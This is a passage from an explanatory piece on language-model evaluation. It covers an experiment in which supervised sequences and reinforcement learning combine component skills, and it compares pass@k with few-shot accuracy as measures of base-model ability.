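| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 mixed sequences | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

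Models trained on F and G separately could do both operations almost perfectly, but two of the three learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never completed a rewarded sequence. A few hundred supervised examples of complete sequences made success possible, and reinforcement learning then extended it to many more problems. In this experiment, the two methods' roles were the reverse of what the usual contrast between imitation and discovery would suggest.

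Gemma's result shows how easily sampling can miss a rare ability. After separate training on F and G, but before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the held-out problems in 9,600 attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised its pass@64 to 50%. Qu later found that, before reinforcement learning, the model had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 128,000 attempts. At about that rate, 9,600 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average. The held-out attempts alone would suggest that reinforcement learning created the ability, but the larger sample shows that the model already had a trace of it.

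The experiment gives less support for measuring component skills. Models that saw G only within 300 mixed sequences still failed almost every isolated test of G, although they used it correctly in some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the results do not show that component scores predict anything that the rate of complete solutions does not. Component skills may still matter indirectly, since after 100 mixed sequences, all three models that already knew both operations solved some problems, while those that had practised only F solved none. The experiment used small models and an artificial task with known components, whereas most real problems can be divided into steps in several ways.

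The order of training may matter too. Qu cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints and found improvements at large k as well as at k = 1. When supervised tuning came first, reinforcement learning tended only to concentrate the model on answers it already favoured. Some of the narrowing in other studies may therefore depend on earlier supervised tuning.

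### Pass@k compared with few-shot accuracy

Few-shot accuracy measures how often a base model succeeds when examples have made the task clear. Pass@k, as researchers usually apply it, measures whether the model succeeds at least once in k attempts without those examples. The two results can differ widely. The base model in the invented example would rarely succeed on its first attempt but would almost always succeed at least once in 256.

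An average score near zero also doesn't show whether a model has a small chance of solving every problem or solves only a few easy ones. Snell and colleagues reported a few-shot score of 0.04% for Llama-2 13B on APPS, the programming test. If the model had that chance on every problem, its pass@256 would be about 10%. If all its successes came from a few easy problems, more attempts would hardly help. Repeated sampling would distinguish the two cases.

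Researchers cannot use pass@k to determine whether a base model has the ability that QNLI or MMLU is meant to test, because repeated guessing soon finds the right option. Few-shot accuracy can at least be compared with chance. To use pass@k on essays and conversation, researchers also need a reliable way to decide which answers count as correct.

Pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a base model can do when the prompt contains no worked examples. Yue and colleagues left examples out to avoid influencing the model's reasoning, and found that the base model often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Worked examples might reduce these failures. The base models overtook the trained ones even without them, which strengthens the finding, but a base model that fails in 256 zero-shot attempts may still succeed with a better prompt.

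Few-shot accuracy and pass@k also suit different predictions. In the 90-model study, few-shot accuracy predicted fairly well how a tuned model would do on unfamiliar tasks. Pass@k is more relevant to whether a model will produce anything for reinforcement learning to reward. Qu cites research by Kang and colleagues (2025) in which pass@k at large k predicted the results of reinforcement learning much better than accuracy after supervised tuning did. Neither prediction helps a user find the one correct answer among 256 samples. Choosing it can take up to 8 bits of information per problem, which a program-length measure would include but pass@k leaves out.
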